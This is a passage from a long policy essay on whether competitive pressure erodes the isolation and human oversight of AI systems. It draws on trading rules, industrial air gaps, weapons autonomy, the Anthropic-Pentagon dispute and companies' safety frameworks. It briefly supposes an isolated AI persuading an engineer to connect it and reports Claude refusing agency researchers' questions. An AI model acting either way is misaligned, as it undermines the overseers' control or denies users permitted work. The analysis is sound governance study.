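If speed is profitable only because an exchange serves whoever arrives first, the exchange can change that rule for everyone. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at one price. In such a batch auction, arriving 10 microseconds earlier matters only if news breaks in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which happens about one time in 10,000. The market maker usually has time to correct its price. If it doesn't, the other firms have to compete on price rather than speed. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that removing latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent.

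Taiwan offers a rare test in reverse, because its stock exchange switched from batch to continuous trading in March 2020. Until then, it was the only large exchange that matched orders mainly in batches, which by the end ran every five seconds. Indriawan and colleagues compared 100 large Taiwanese shares with similar Korean ones, because the pandemic was disrupting both markets at the time. In the table, costs are in hundredths of one per cent of the share price.

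| Part of the trading cost | Before | After | Change attributed to the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market makers' losses to traders who anticipated the next price move | 4.66 | 8.43 | +36.4% |
| The rest of the market makers' margin | 17.73 | 15.07 | −10.9% |
| Total cost to the investor | 22.38 | about 23.5 | +5.1% |

Market makers lost more to well-timed trades after the switch, as the theory predicts. The increase in total cost is less certain. The first two percentages roughly cancel out when applied to the averages before the switch, and Indriawan and colleagues themselves found no overall increase for less frequently traded shares. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compares Taiwan with the shares of Hong Kong's exchange operator and reaches the opposite conclusion, that continuous trading made dealing cheaper and prices more stable.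 Citadel Securities is one of the largest high-frequency traders, so it profits from continuous markets. Its comparison with a single company also seems weaker than one with 100 matched shares.

While the rule was in force, no trader in Taiwan could gain by breaking it, because the exchange's computer decided when to match orders. The exchange later dropped the rule because, according to the Taipei Times (2020), it expected continuous trading to be more efficient and to give investors more information before they traded. Exchanges also have a commercial reason to prefer continuous trading, since they earn money from trading volume. Volume rose after the switch, probably because of the extra races. Indriawan and his co-authors think this helps to explain why so few exchanges have adopted batches. A rule can therefore end competition between traders and still leave the exchange with a reason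 to abandon it.

A speed bump is a smaller change. The American exchange IEX sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. Judge Rosenbaum (2026) explains in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* how this protects market makers. News takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. IEX's software watches prices on the other exchanges and can often correct an outdated offer before the racing traders' orders get through the coil.

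Citadel Securities has gone to court to stop IEX and lost, in 2022 over shares and in May 2026 over options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. In the second case, the judges deferred to the SEC on whether the problem existed and whether the remedy would work, as Notice & Comment's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed* points out, rather than measuring the delay's benefits themselves. Traders can also avoid the delay by using another exchange. Nine years after it opened, IEX handled a little over 2.5 per cent of American share trading, according to Markets Media's *IEX Moves Toward Q1 2026 Launch for Options Exchange* (2025). A voluntary delay can evidently survive, but it hasn't slowed the market as a whole.

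None of these rules restored human approval. IEX's delay is about 700 times shorter than a person's reaction time, and even a tenth of a second is too short for a person to react. Only a trading halt gives people time to think. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7 per cent in a day, and they did so four times in March 2020. Prices fell further after some of those halts, but nobody can know how far they would have fallen without them. TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity* reports that Taiwan's exchange shortened its "cooling-off periods" in 2026 because investors complained that they could not adjust their holdings during a sell-off. Analysts warned that the shorter pauses could lead to bigger price swings.

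### How the air gap wore away

Industrial plants kept their control systems isolated for a different reason. An air gap let operators run equipment safely without having to make it secure. The computers that open valves and run turbines often stay in service for decades, and many older ones carry out any command they receive without checking who sent it. Updating them may mean stopping production. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 guide to securing these systems, they were originally isolated and used specialised technology, but cheap standard networking has since replaced much of it.

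Most owners of industrial networks gave up the air gap for convenience, without competing over microseconds as trading firms did. Managers wanted live production figures for planning and billing. A turbine's manufacturer could diagnose a fault from another continent in minutes, while an engineer might take two days to reach the site. Each connection had a good reason, but the people who approved it may not have known about the others.

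By 2011 this separation had mostly disappeared, at least in the plants that American officials inspected. Sean McGurk, who then ran the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity centre, told Congress that in hundreds of assessments of private companies his teams had never found a control network fully separate from the company's business network. On average, they found 11 direct connections between the two. These companies may not have been typical, but many presumably believed their systems were isolated.

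Even a real air gap has to let some things through, because staff need to load new software and copy data. The attackers behind Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, used such transfers to reach Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. They first infected Iranian companies that supplied industrial equipment and services. The program could travel on USB sticks, so a contractor could carry it inside without knowing. Once there, it changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

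Stuxnet is weak evidence about whether competition defeats isolation, because Natanz's owners had not given up isolation for profit. It does show that an air gap depends on the daily habits of everyone who carries files across it. The gap also made the attack much harder. The attackers could not count on sending the program instructions once it was inside, so they had to build in everything it needed beforehand, which took detailed knowledge of the plant. An owner who gives up isolation because it is imperfect loses that protection.

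### Where separation has lasted

Nuclear power stations have kept their most important systems apart for much longer. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down if measurements such as temperature or pressure leave their safe range. In 2009 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required operators to protect their digital safety and control equipment from cyberattack. Its guidance describes a design in which data can flow from the most critical systems to less critical ones but never back. Operators can enforce this with a data diode, a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can reverse the flow.

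The diode removes the most common reason for connecting a plant. Managers and engineers can watch live readings from their offices but cannot send commands to the reactor from there. Isolation has few other drawbacks for this kind of system, because its task hardly changes from year to year, it needs only measurements from its own sensors, and it must work when everything outside has failed. A rival station would gain almost nothing by connecting the same equipment to the internet.

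Regulation also keeps the separation in place. Every American reactor operator needs a licence from the same commission, so none can undercut the others by dropping the separation. Owners also have strong reasons of their own to comply, since a serious accident can destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars.

Nuclear operators used to be less careful. In January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer reached the Davis-Besse nuclear station in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the company's firewall. It disabled a display of safety information for almost five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and the staff had older instruments that the worm could not affect. McGurk's teams later found the same kind of convenient link in other industries. The nuclear industry already had strong incentives to keep systems apart in 2003, but they did not prevent this link, so the binding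 rule and regular inspections probably matter a good deal.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

An AI company's customers rarely compete in microseconds. The closest match to high-frequency trading is work in which opponents react to each other, such as defending against automated cyberattacks or bidding for online advertisements. In such work, an owner who waits for human approval can lose every time, and even a terrible accident may lead only to better automatic limits. A law firm that uses AI to check contracts is more like the pension fund. It can take an hour longer than a rival and still keep its clients if its work is good.

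Latency arbitrage is also close to zero-sum, because the market maker loses what the winner of a race gains, just as integration in the invented game with two developers only moved customers from one to the other. Slowing every trader down by a tenth of a second would therefore do the public almost no harm. But integrated AI often does something useful, such as repairing software sooner or answering a patient the same day, and a rule that slowed all of it would destroy much of that value. Customers would therefore oppose such a rule, as would the fastest firms.

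An exchange has another advantage that AI regulators mostly lack, which is that all the rivals must send their orders through one computer that can delay them equally and record every attempt. Companies use AI agents on their own premises, where no outsider sees how much authority the agents have. Comparable control might be possible at points that many agents have to pass through. For example, a payment network could settle all transfers started by AI systems once an hour, so that an agent that paid without approval would gain little over one that waited twenty minutes for a clerk to approve the payment.

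The history of industrial networks resembles ordinary office use of AI more closely, because engineers added connections one at a time, each for a sensible reason. An AI adviser can lose its isolation in the same gradual way. The comparison is limited, though, because an air gap protects trusted equipment from hostile outsiders, while strict isolation of an AI protects outsiders from a system its owner doesn't fully trust. Control networks also don't give advice, whereas people read an isolated AI's answers and act on them every day, so the AI could persuade an engineer to connect it.

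The nuclear solution is hard to copy for a related reason. A protection system does one simple thing with a few measurements, so its owner loses little by cutting it off. The owner of an AI adviser loses more, because the adviser is useful for dealing with almost any question, and many of those questions require current information from outside.

A data diode pointing the other way could supply some of that information. A hospital could continuously copy its patient records to an isolated AI, which would then have live data but no network connection for sending anything out, not even a search query. This would remove one of the main reasons for connecting an AI adviser, but there would still be a delay because a doctor would have to read each answer and act on it.

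## Precedents from states and armed forces

No regulator can impose the same rule on all states, as regulators can on trading firms and power stations, and a state that falls behind its rivals can lose territory as well as trade. If competition makes isolation impossible to maintain, armed forces should therefore provide some of the clearest examples.

### How rivalry between states selects technologies

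The political scientist Allan Dafoe explains this pressure in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinists believe that technology shapes society more than people's wishes shape technology. Dafoe suggests a mechanism, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. States differ in their technology and organisation, and some of these choices bring more wealth or military power than others. The states that gain power this way can conquer their neighbours, and neighbours who fear conquest copy them. Eventually the most competitive arrangement spreads everywhere, even if most people would have preferred a different one.

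This works only if rivals seriously threaten each other and the technology gives a real advantage. Dafoe also thinks that competition may leave few options over centuries and across continents, but that people within one country and one generation have much more freedom to decide whether and how to use a technology.

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, examined when countries adopted major technologies over about two centuries. Countries adopted them faster when power was spread among many states than when a few states dominated. Milner and Solstad argue that leaders promote new technology because they fear attack or coercion, so the pressure to adopt it rises and falls with rivalry between states.

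Economic pressure alone can be slow. Suppose two states have equally large economies, but one isolates its AI systems while the other integrates them and grows half a percentage point faster each year. The second economy would be 5 per cent larger after ten years, 28 per cent larger after fifty, and twice as large after about 140. A government could maintain isolation for a generation despite that gap, but in a war a much smaller disadvantage could lead to defeat within weeks.

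Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) also suggests that economic competition takes decades. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are useful in almost every industry. He argues that a country gains more from spreading such a technology through its economy than from inventing it or dominating one new industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools and standardised parts, which American firms used in many industries, and to schools that trained many ordinary engineers. Japan led in several kinds of electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

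If Ding is right, a state could isolate its few most powerful AI systems without falling far behind, as long as its firms used ordinary ones well. This weakens the dominance doctrine, because a lead of a few months in the best model matters less if firms need decades to learn to use it. But many of the ordinary systems would need access to the firms' records and machines, so the same theory suggests that isolating AI throughout an economy would be expensive.

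### Japan's guns

People who think a society can give up a powerful technology often cite Japan. Portuguese travellers brought guns there in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and within a few decades warlords were arming thousands of foot soldiers with them. The Tokugawa family defeated its last major rivals in 1615. Its military government, the shogunate, required gunmakers to have a licence. By 1639 it had also expelled the Portuguese and forbidden Japanese people to travel abroad. The Dutch were the only Europeans who could still trade there, and they had to stay in Nagasaki.

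These limits on foreign contact lasted for more than 200 years. The shogunate was strong enough to enforce them. It made regional lords spend alternate years in the capital and leave their families there permanently, so a lord who secretly built up an army put his family at risk. The sea also kept rivals at a distance, and no foreign power made a serious attempt to invade.

In 1853 an American squadron with steam warships entered the bay near Japan's capital and demanded that the country open its ports. Most Japanese guns were still matchlocks, which European armies had abandoned around 1700. The shogunate signed a treaty the next year. Regional lords then bought modern rifles, and in 1868 some of them helped overthrow the shogunate.

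Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularised the story that Japan's warriors had turned back to the sword, partly because they thought guns dishonourable. Historians have since disputed much of this. David Howell has shown that villagers owned large numbers of guns, which they used to protect crops from animals, and lords kept more in their armouries. Japan kept its firearms but regulated them, and largely stopped improving them once the wars were over.

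Historians also disagree about how much guns had changed Japan. Stephen Morillo's *Guns and Government*, which compares Japan with Europe, describes two camps. One treats gunpowder weapons as the main cause of military and political change, while the other points to a mixture of causes but has not agreed on which ones. Morillo thinks the first view is popular partly because it is simple. He argues that stronger regional governments in Japan had begun to build large infantry forces before guns arrived, and that guns then proved useful to them.

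Japan is weak evidence that a state can give up a weapon its enemies are using, because the shogunate had already defeated its enemies. Dafoe's theory would predict little pressure to improve guns then, and strong pressure once the American ships arrived.

### China's ships

Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming dynasty sent seven huge fleets under the admiral Zheng He to South-East Asia, India and eventually East Africa. The government then stopped the voyages and, over the following decades, restricted shipbuilding. A ban on private overseas trade had been in force since 1371.

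The voyages had cost a great deal and brought in little revenue. The government also faced a more urgent threat on land from the Mongols, who captured the emperor in 1449. No foreign navy threatened China at the time, so the government could neglect long-distance seafaring with little immediate danger.

The ban on private trade lasted almost 200 years, though officials enforced it unevenly. Merchants turned to smuggling, which could make them a fortune, and some worked with pirates. After severe fighting along the coast in the 1550s, the government legalised much of the trade in 1567, mainly under pressure from its own subjects. An AI laboratory could face a similar problem if its employees found isolation so inconvenient that they made their own connections, as staff did at many industrial plants.

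The Ming government gave up expensive naval expeditions but kept adopting weapons that helped against the enemies it faced. Historians dispute the popular account that China abandoned the oceans to Europe, noting that Chinese merchants kept sailing and the navy remained strong near home. Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522, and the Ming then copied Portuguese cannon. A Chinese fleet also beat the Dutch in 1633.

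Outside pressure does not always produce rapid change. *Best practices and elite belief* (2025), which compares China and Japan in the nineteenth century, notes that the Qing dynasty had inherited a large, populous and wealthy country. Britain defeated China in 1842, eleven years before the American ships reached Japan, yet Japan modernised its armed forces faster. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into treating technology as the cause of events without saying so. Because we know which technology eventually won, that mistake is easy to make with these two cases.

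The writer Bill McKibben used both cases to argue that societies can renounce dangerous research. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that Japan later fought in the Second World War and that China now has a navy. McKibben also cited the pesticide DDT and the ozone-damaging gases called CFCs. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that both had reasonable substitutes, while general AI probably has none. They know of no general, multi-use technology that people have given up for good.

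That is a strong objection to a permanent ban on AI, but a weaker one to isolation, because a state that isolates a system still uses it. Isolation might also need to last only until researchers can make integrated systems safe, and most proposals require far less than 200 years.

### Seconds to decide

Armed forces have been reducing the human role in weapons for decades. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a study in which Wallach and Allen reported that the US military wanted to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would supervise attacks instead of ordering each one.

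Some missile defence systems already gave operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, according to a Human Rights Watch report that Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite. Sotala and Yampolskiy call these systems automatic rather than autonomous, because they follow set steps in a predictable setting.

The time is so short because the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can't detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile then reaches the ship in about 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, or about 31 seconds at 900. A crew that spent ten seconds approving each shot could stop at most three of the faster missiles, even if its interceptors reached their targets instantly, so an attacker could get past it by sending four.

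The crew can instead approve the whole defence in advance by switching the system to automatic when they expect an attack, much as a programmer might approve an agent's plan and then let it run. The crew still make a decision, but before they know what will appear on the radar.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three people. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi missiles during the main fighting, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. At that ratio, even a very low rate of mistakes could kill more allies than the system saved. The board recommended giving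 operators more oversight of the system.

Armed forces do not always move towards autonomy, because the best arrangement depends on which aircraft are nearby. One that protects a ship from a mass attack can endanger friendly aircraft when they make up most of the traffic. US policy reflects this. The defence department's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not a person's approval for every shot. Its rules are looser for supervised systems that defend crews against sudden or very large attacks than for other autonomous weapons.

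Governments can also fail to automate as fast as they want to. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that in 2000 the US Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The armed forces missed both targets. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), by Generous, Cook and Pruet, three researchers connected with Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that such delays are now dangerous. It says that American defence agencies can make little use of the most powerful AI models, and contrasts this with close ties between AI companies and the army in China. The comparison is an example of competitive pressure, whether or not China's integration works as well as the researchers believe.

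### Drones that lose their pilots

In Ukraine, enemy jamming has given both armies a reason to automate that has little to do with human reaction times. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera, but jammers near the target can cut the link during the last few hundred metres. With automatic guidance, the pilot marks a target while the link still works, and software steers the drone the rest of the way.

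In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2025), Kateryna Bondar reports that automatic guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. An attack that had needed eight or nine drones could succeed with one or two.

These numbers are reasonably consistent. If 10–20 per cent of drones succeed, a hit takes five to ten drones on average, and if 70–80 per cent succeed, it takes fewer than one and a half. But they are estimates from the field, and crews may have saved the guided drones for targets they expected to hit. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, reported that 60–80 per cent of ordinary drones failed to reach their targets, so 20–40 per cent reached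 them, more than the 10–20 per cent above.

| Estimate for ordinary drones | Success without guidance | Success with guidance (Bondar) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bondar | 10–20% | 70–80% | 3.5 to 8 times |
| Watling and Reynolds | 20–40% | 70–80% | 1.75 to 4 times |

The advantage is large even on the more cautious estimate. If guidance made each drone a fifth more expensive and raised its success rate only from 40 to 70 per cent, each hit would still cost nearly a third less. An army short of drones and pilots would find such guidance hard to refuse, especially if its enemy had the same equipment.

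The pilot still chooses the target, so this kind of guidance removes less human judgement than the phrase "autonomous weapon" suggests. But if the link fails after the pilot has marked a vehicle, nobody can supervise or stop the attack in its last seconds, even if a civilian walks up to the vehicle.

Both armies also have a way to defeat jamming that keeps the pilot in control. They fly some drones on a fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind the drone and carries the video and commands. Jammers cannot affect the cable, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, so it does not suit every attack. Its wide use shows that the armies wanted drones that hit their targets, and that removing the pilot was only one way to get them.

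### A supplier that kept its limits

Armed forces buy most of their AI models from private companies, which can attach conditions. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department (now also called the Department of War) tested what happens when a supplier refuses to drop its conditions.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Claude was far from isolated at the time. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the armed forces were already using it in classified systems and, by one account, in the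 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic had already accepted most of the steps towards autonomy, and the two sides were arguing about the last one.

In February 2026 Anthropic rejected a demand from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to remove the limits. On 3 March he excluded its products from the department's supply chain under two laws. Anthropic lost its military contracts, and the department could also bar its other contractors from using Claude on department work.

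Anthropic's rivals were ready to take its place. xAI had reportedly accepted the department's terms for classified work a few days before OpenAI announced its own agreement at the end of February. OpenAI said the agreement allowed all lawful uses but barred domestic mass surveillance. It also barred using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves, and keep its own safety filters. These limits resemble Anthropic's, but the one on weapons depends partly on a policy that the department can change.

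The courts have disagreed about the exclusion. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the department had misused one of the two laws and had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. The majority read that law as not requiring a supplier to have hostile intentions.

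Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the D.C. Circuit majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Department of War feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later fixed the refusals. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority concluded the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

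The exclusion was still in force in November. The department had set a deadline of 30 September for ending all work involving Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

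The dispute supports the premise that a supplier with limits loses business to suppliers with fewer. It also shows that the government can exert more pressure than an ordinary customer, who would normally just buy elsewhere, because it could stop other companies from using the product in their work for it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operations. Companies will have to consider that risk before adding such restrictions.

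But losing the department did not ruin Anthropic. The company says that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has confirmed. On 19 November it raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, and the price rose 17 per cent on the first day. Investors evidently thought that Anthropic could prosper with its other customers. A supplier can therefore keep a narrow limit if most of its customers don't mind, but the limit did not last inside the armed forces because they could switch to another model.

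### Nuclear weapons and human control

States have kept people in charge of their most destructive weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

A state with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines can respond more slowly than a missile defence system must, even though an intercontinental missile arrives in about 30 minutes. It can absorb an attack, take hours to decide and still retaliate. Keeping a person in charge therefore barely weakens its power to deter an enemy, while under automatic launch a false alarm could destroy the country. A government that expected to lose all its weapons in the first attack would have a strong reason to launch automatically.

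In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would have been much larger and correctly reported the alarm as false. A human approver who adds nothing to routine decisions may still be worth keeping for rare cases like this one.

The Soviet Union came closer to automating nuclear retaliation because its leaders worried that an attack might kill them before they could respond. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), they considered a fully automatic system but rejected it. The version they built, called Perimeter, weakened human control but left the final decision to a few officers in a deep bunker.

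The 2024 statement has no provision for inspections and does not include Russia. It is also narrow, leaving both countries free to use AI to interpret warnings and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might follow that advice without much thought, much as doctors might have followed APACHE.

### Bans on particular weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. No state has openly used them in war since then. But the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built a very large weapons programme after signing it. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

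The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, before there was a treaty. It could do so because it already had nuclear weapons, and because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. The Soviet programme shows that a rival may judge the same weapon differently, and that a state can keep to a ban for years while its main enemy breaks it. American security did not collapse, which suggests that the weapons gave the Soviet Union little usable advantage.

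Sotala and Yampolskiy report James Hughes's objection to using the biological weapons ban as a model for AI. States gave up these weapons but kept peaceful biotechnology, such as vaccine research. Hughes expects no clear line between safe and dangerous research in general AI. Isolation offers a somewhat clearer line, because an inspector can check whether a computer has a network connection, but someone can add one after the inspector leaves.

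States banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. A 1995 protocol, in force since 1998, prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It allows lasers that measure distance or guide bombs, although these can also damage eyes. Armies gave up very little, since they had many other ways to disable a soldier, and they kept the lasers they valued most. The United States had cancelled a laser weapon shortly before states adopted the protocol.

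### The talks on autonomous weapons

The blinding-laser ban is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particularly harmful or indiscriminate weapons. The treaty's members have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years, with much less success.

States' latest review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross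 called it a missed opportunity.

About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention under which the talks were held has 128 members and works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations. The Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, but the resolution cannot bind states that object.

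A treaty without the major military powers would do little to reduce the pressure on their rivals. Ukraine, for example, could hardly give up automatic guidance while Russia kept it. The military value of autonomy has also become clearer since the talks began, so states would lose more by accepting a ban now than ten years ago. By contrast, when blinding lasers were banned in 1995, few armies had any to give up.

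### Why some restraints lasted

The cases differ most in how much a state lost by holding back while a rival did not.

| Restraint | How long it lasted | What it cost the state that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's limits on foreign contact | Over 200 years | Little, until steam warships arrived |
| China's ban on private sea trade | Almost 200 years, with much smuggling | Tax revenue, and later heavy fighting on the coast |
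| Human approval of each shot in missile defence | Until attacks became too fast or too large | Possibly the whole ship |
| Human steering of drones up to the target | Under pressure in Ukraine, though fibre-optic cables help to preserve it | Up to several times as many drones for each hit |
| Human decision to use nuclear weapons | Since 1945 | Very little, if some weapons can survive an attack |
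| Ban on biological weapons | Since 1975, with a large Soviet violation | Little |
| Ban on blinding lasers | Since 1998 | Very little |

Formal agreement seems to matter less than how far restraint puts a state behind its rivals. The United States gave up biological weapons before there was a treaty, and nuclear powers kept people in charge of launches long before they promised to do so. This disadvantage also explains why Japan's restrictions could last two centuries and then collapse within a few years. The shogunate's policy had stayed much the same, but its rivals' ships had improved. A government that isolates its AI systems today could face the same problem if a rival's integrated systems suddenly became much better.

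How much armed forces lose by isolating an AI system depends on the task, so the same armed forces may end up with very different rules for different systems. A general staff that uses AI to plan next year's purchases can leave the system disconnected and wait a week for people to study its advice. For nuclear planning, it might prefer a disconnected system even if no rival did the same, because an enemy could attack any connection. Isolation is almost impossible where a machine has to shoot down a missile or follow a moving vehicle through jamming.

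Restraint is also easier when rivals can see whether others are keeping to it. A blinding laser is a distinct device, but two drones that look identical can run different software, so that only one needs a pilot's approval. An army could even require approval in peacetime and remove the requirement with an update on the first day of a war.

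## Whether commitments, agreements and laws can hold rivals to the same limits

The owner of a useful AI system can lose a lot by isolating it, but part of that loss depends on what rivals do. In the invented game with two developers, a developer loses 30 points' worth of customers if it isolates alone, and none if its rival isolates too. The best answer to the argument that competition defeats isolation is that nobody falls behind by keeping to a limit that every serious rival also faces.

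A common limit removes the fear of losing to a less careful rival, provided it binds everyone who could take advantage of the others. But there would still be other reasons to integrate. A firm that replaces its invoice clerks with an agent saves their wages whether or not other firms do the same. Developers who had all agreed to isolate might therefore all want to end the agreement, and they would be right to if integration had become safe enough.

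### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

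Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the unconditional pledge. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list of measures for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated July, says of the industry-wide list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

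Anthropic thus accepted the competition argument, at least as it applies to promises. It gave up its pledge because it expected pressure from rivals, though it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Holden Karnofsky, who argued for tool AI in 2012 and now works at Anthropic, gave his own view of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. One reader replied that the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was still "massive", because the old text had clearly presented itself as unconditional. Both points seem fair. Anthropic could always change its mind, but breaking a clear public promise is embarrassing, and changing course is less embarrassing under the new policy.

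Some firm commitments remain, depending on where the company's rivals stand:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors at the frontier have strong protections | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
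| Competitors are close behind and some are careless | Nothing specific |

The first two commitments apply only to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic's list does not include the fourth situation, where competition makes restraint hardest. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the list does not cover, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

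Conditional promises can help rivals keep their systems isolated, but they can also leave each rival waiting for the other to start. Suppose two developers each promise to isolate their systems once they have strong evidence that the other has done so. If both already isolate, the promises give each a reason to continue. If neither does, each waits for evidence that the other cannot yet provide, and neither breaks its promise. To end the wait, one developer has to risk isolating first, or both have to start on an agreed date, with someone trustworthy to confirm that they did.

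In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

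These conditions would keep OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but its standards could still fall, because a company that only has to stay above its worst rival can relax each time that rival does. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was one of the main targets of criticism. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to Astra nearing the framework's critical level for hacking ability. The new version may not include the clause on rivals.

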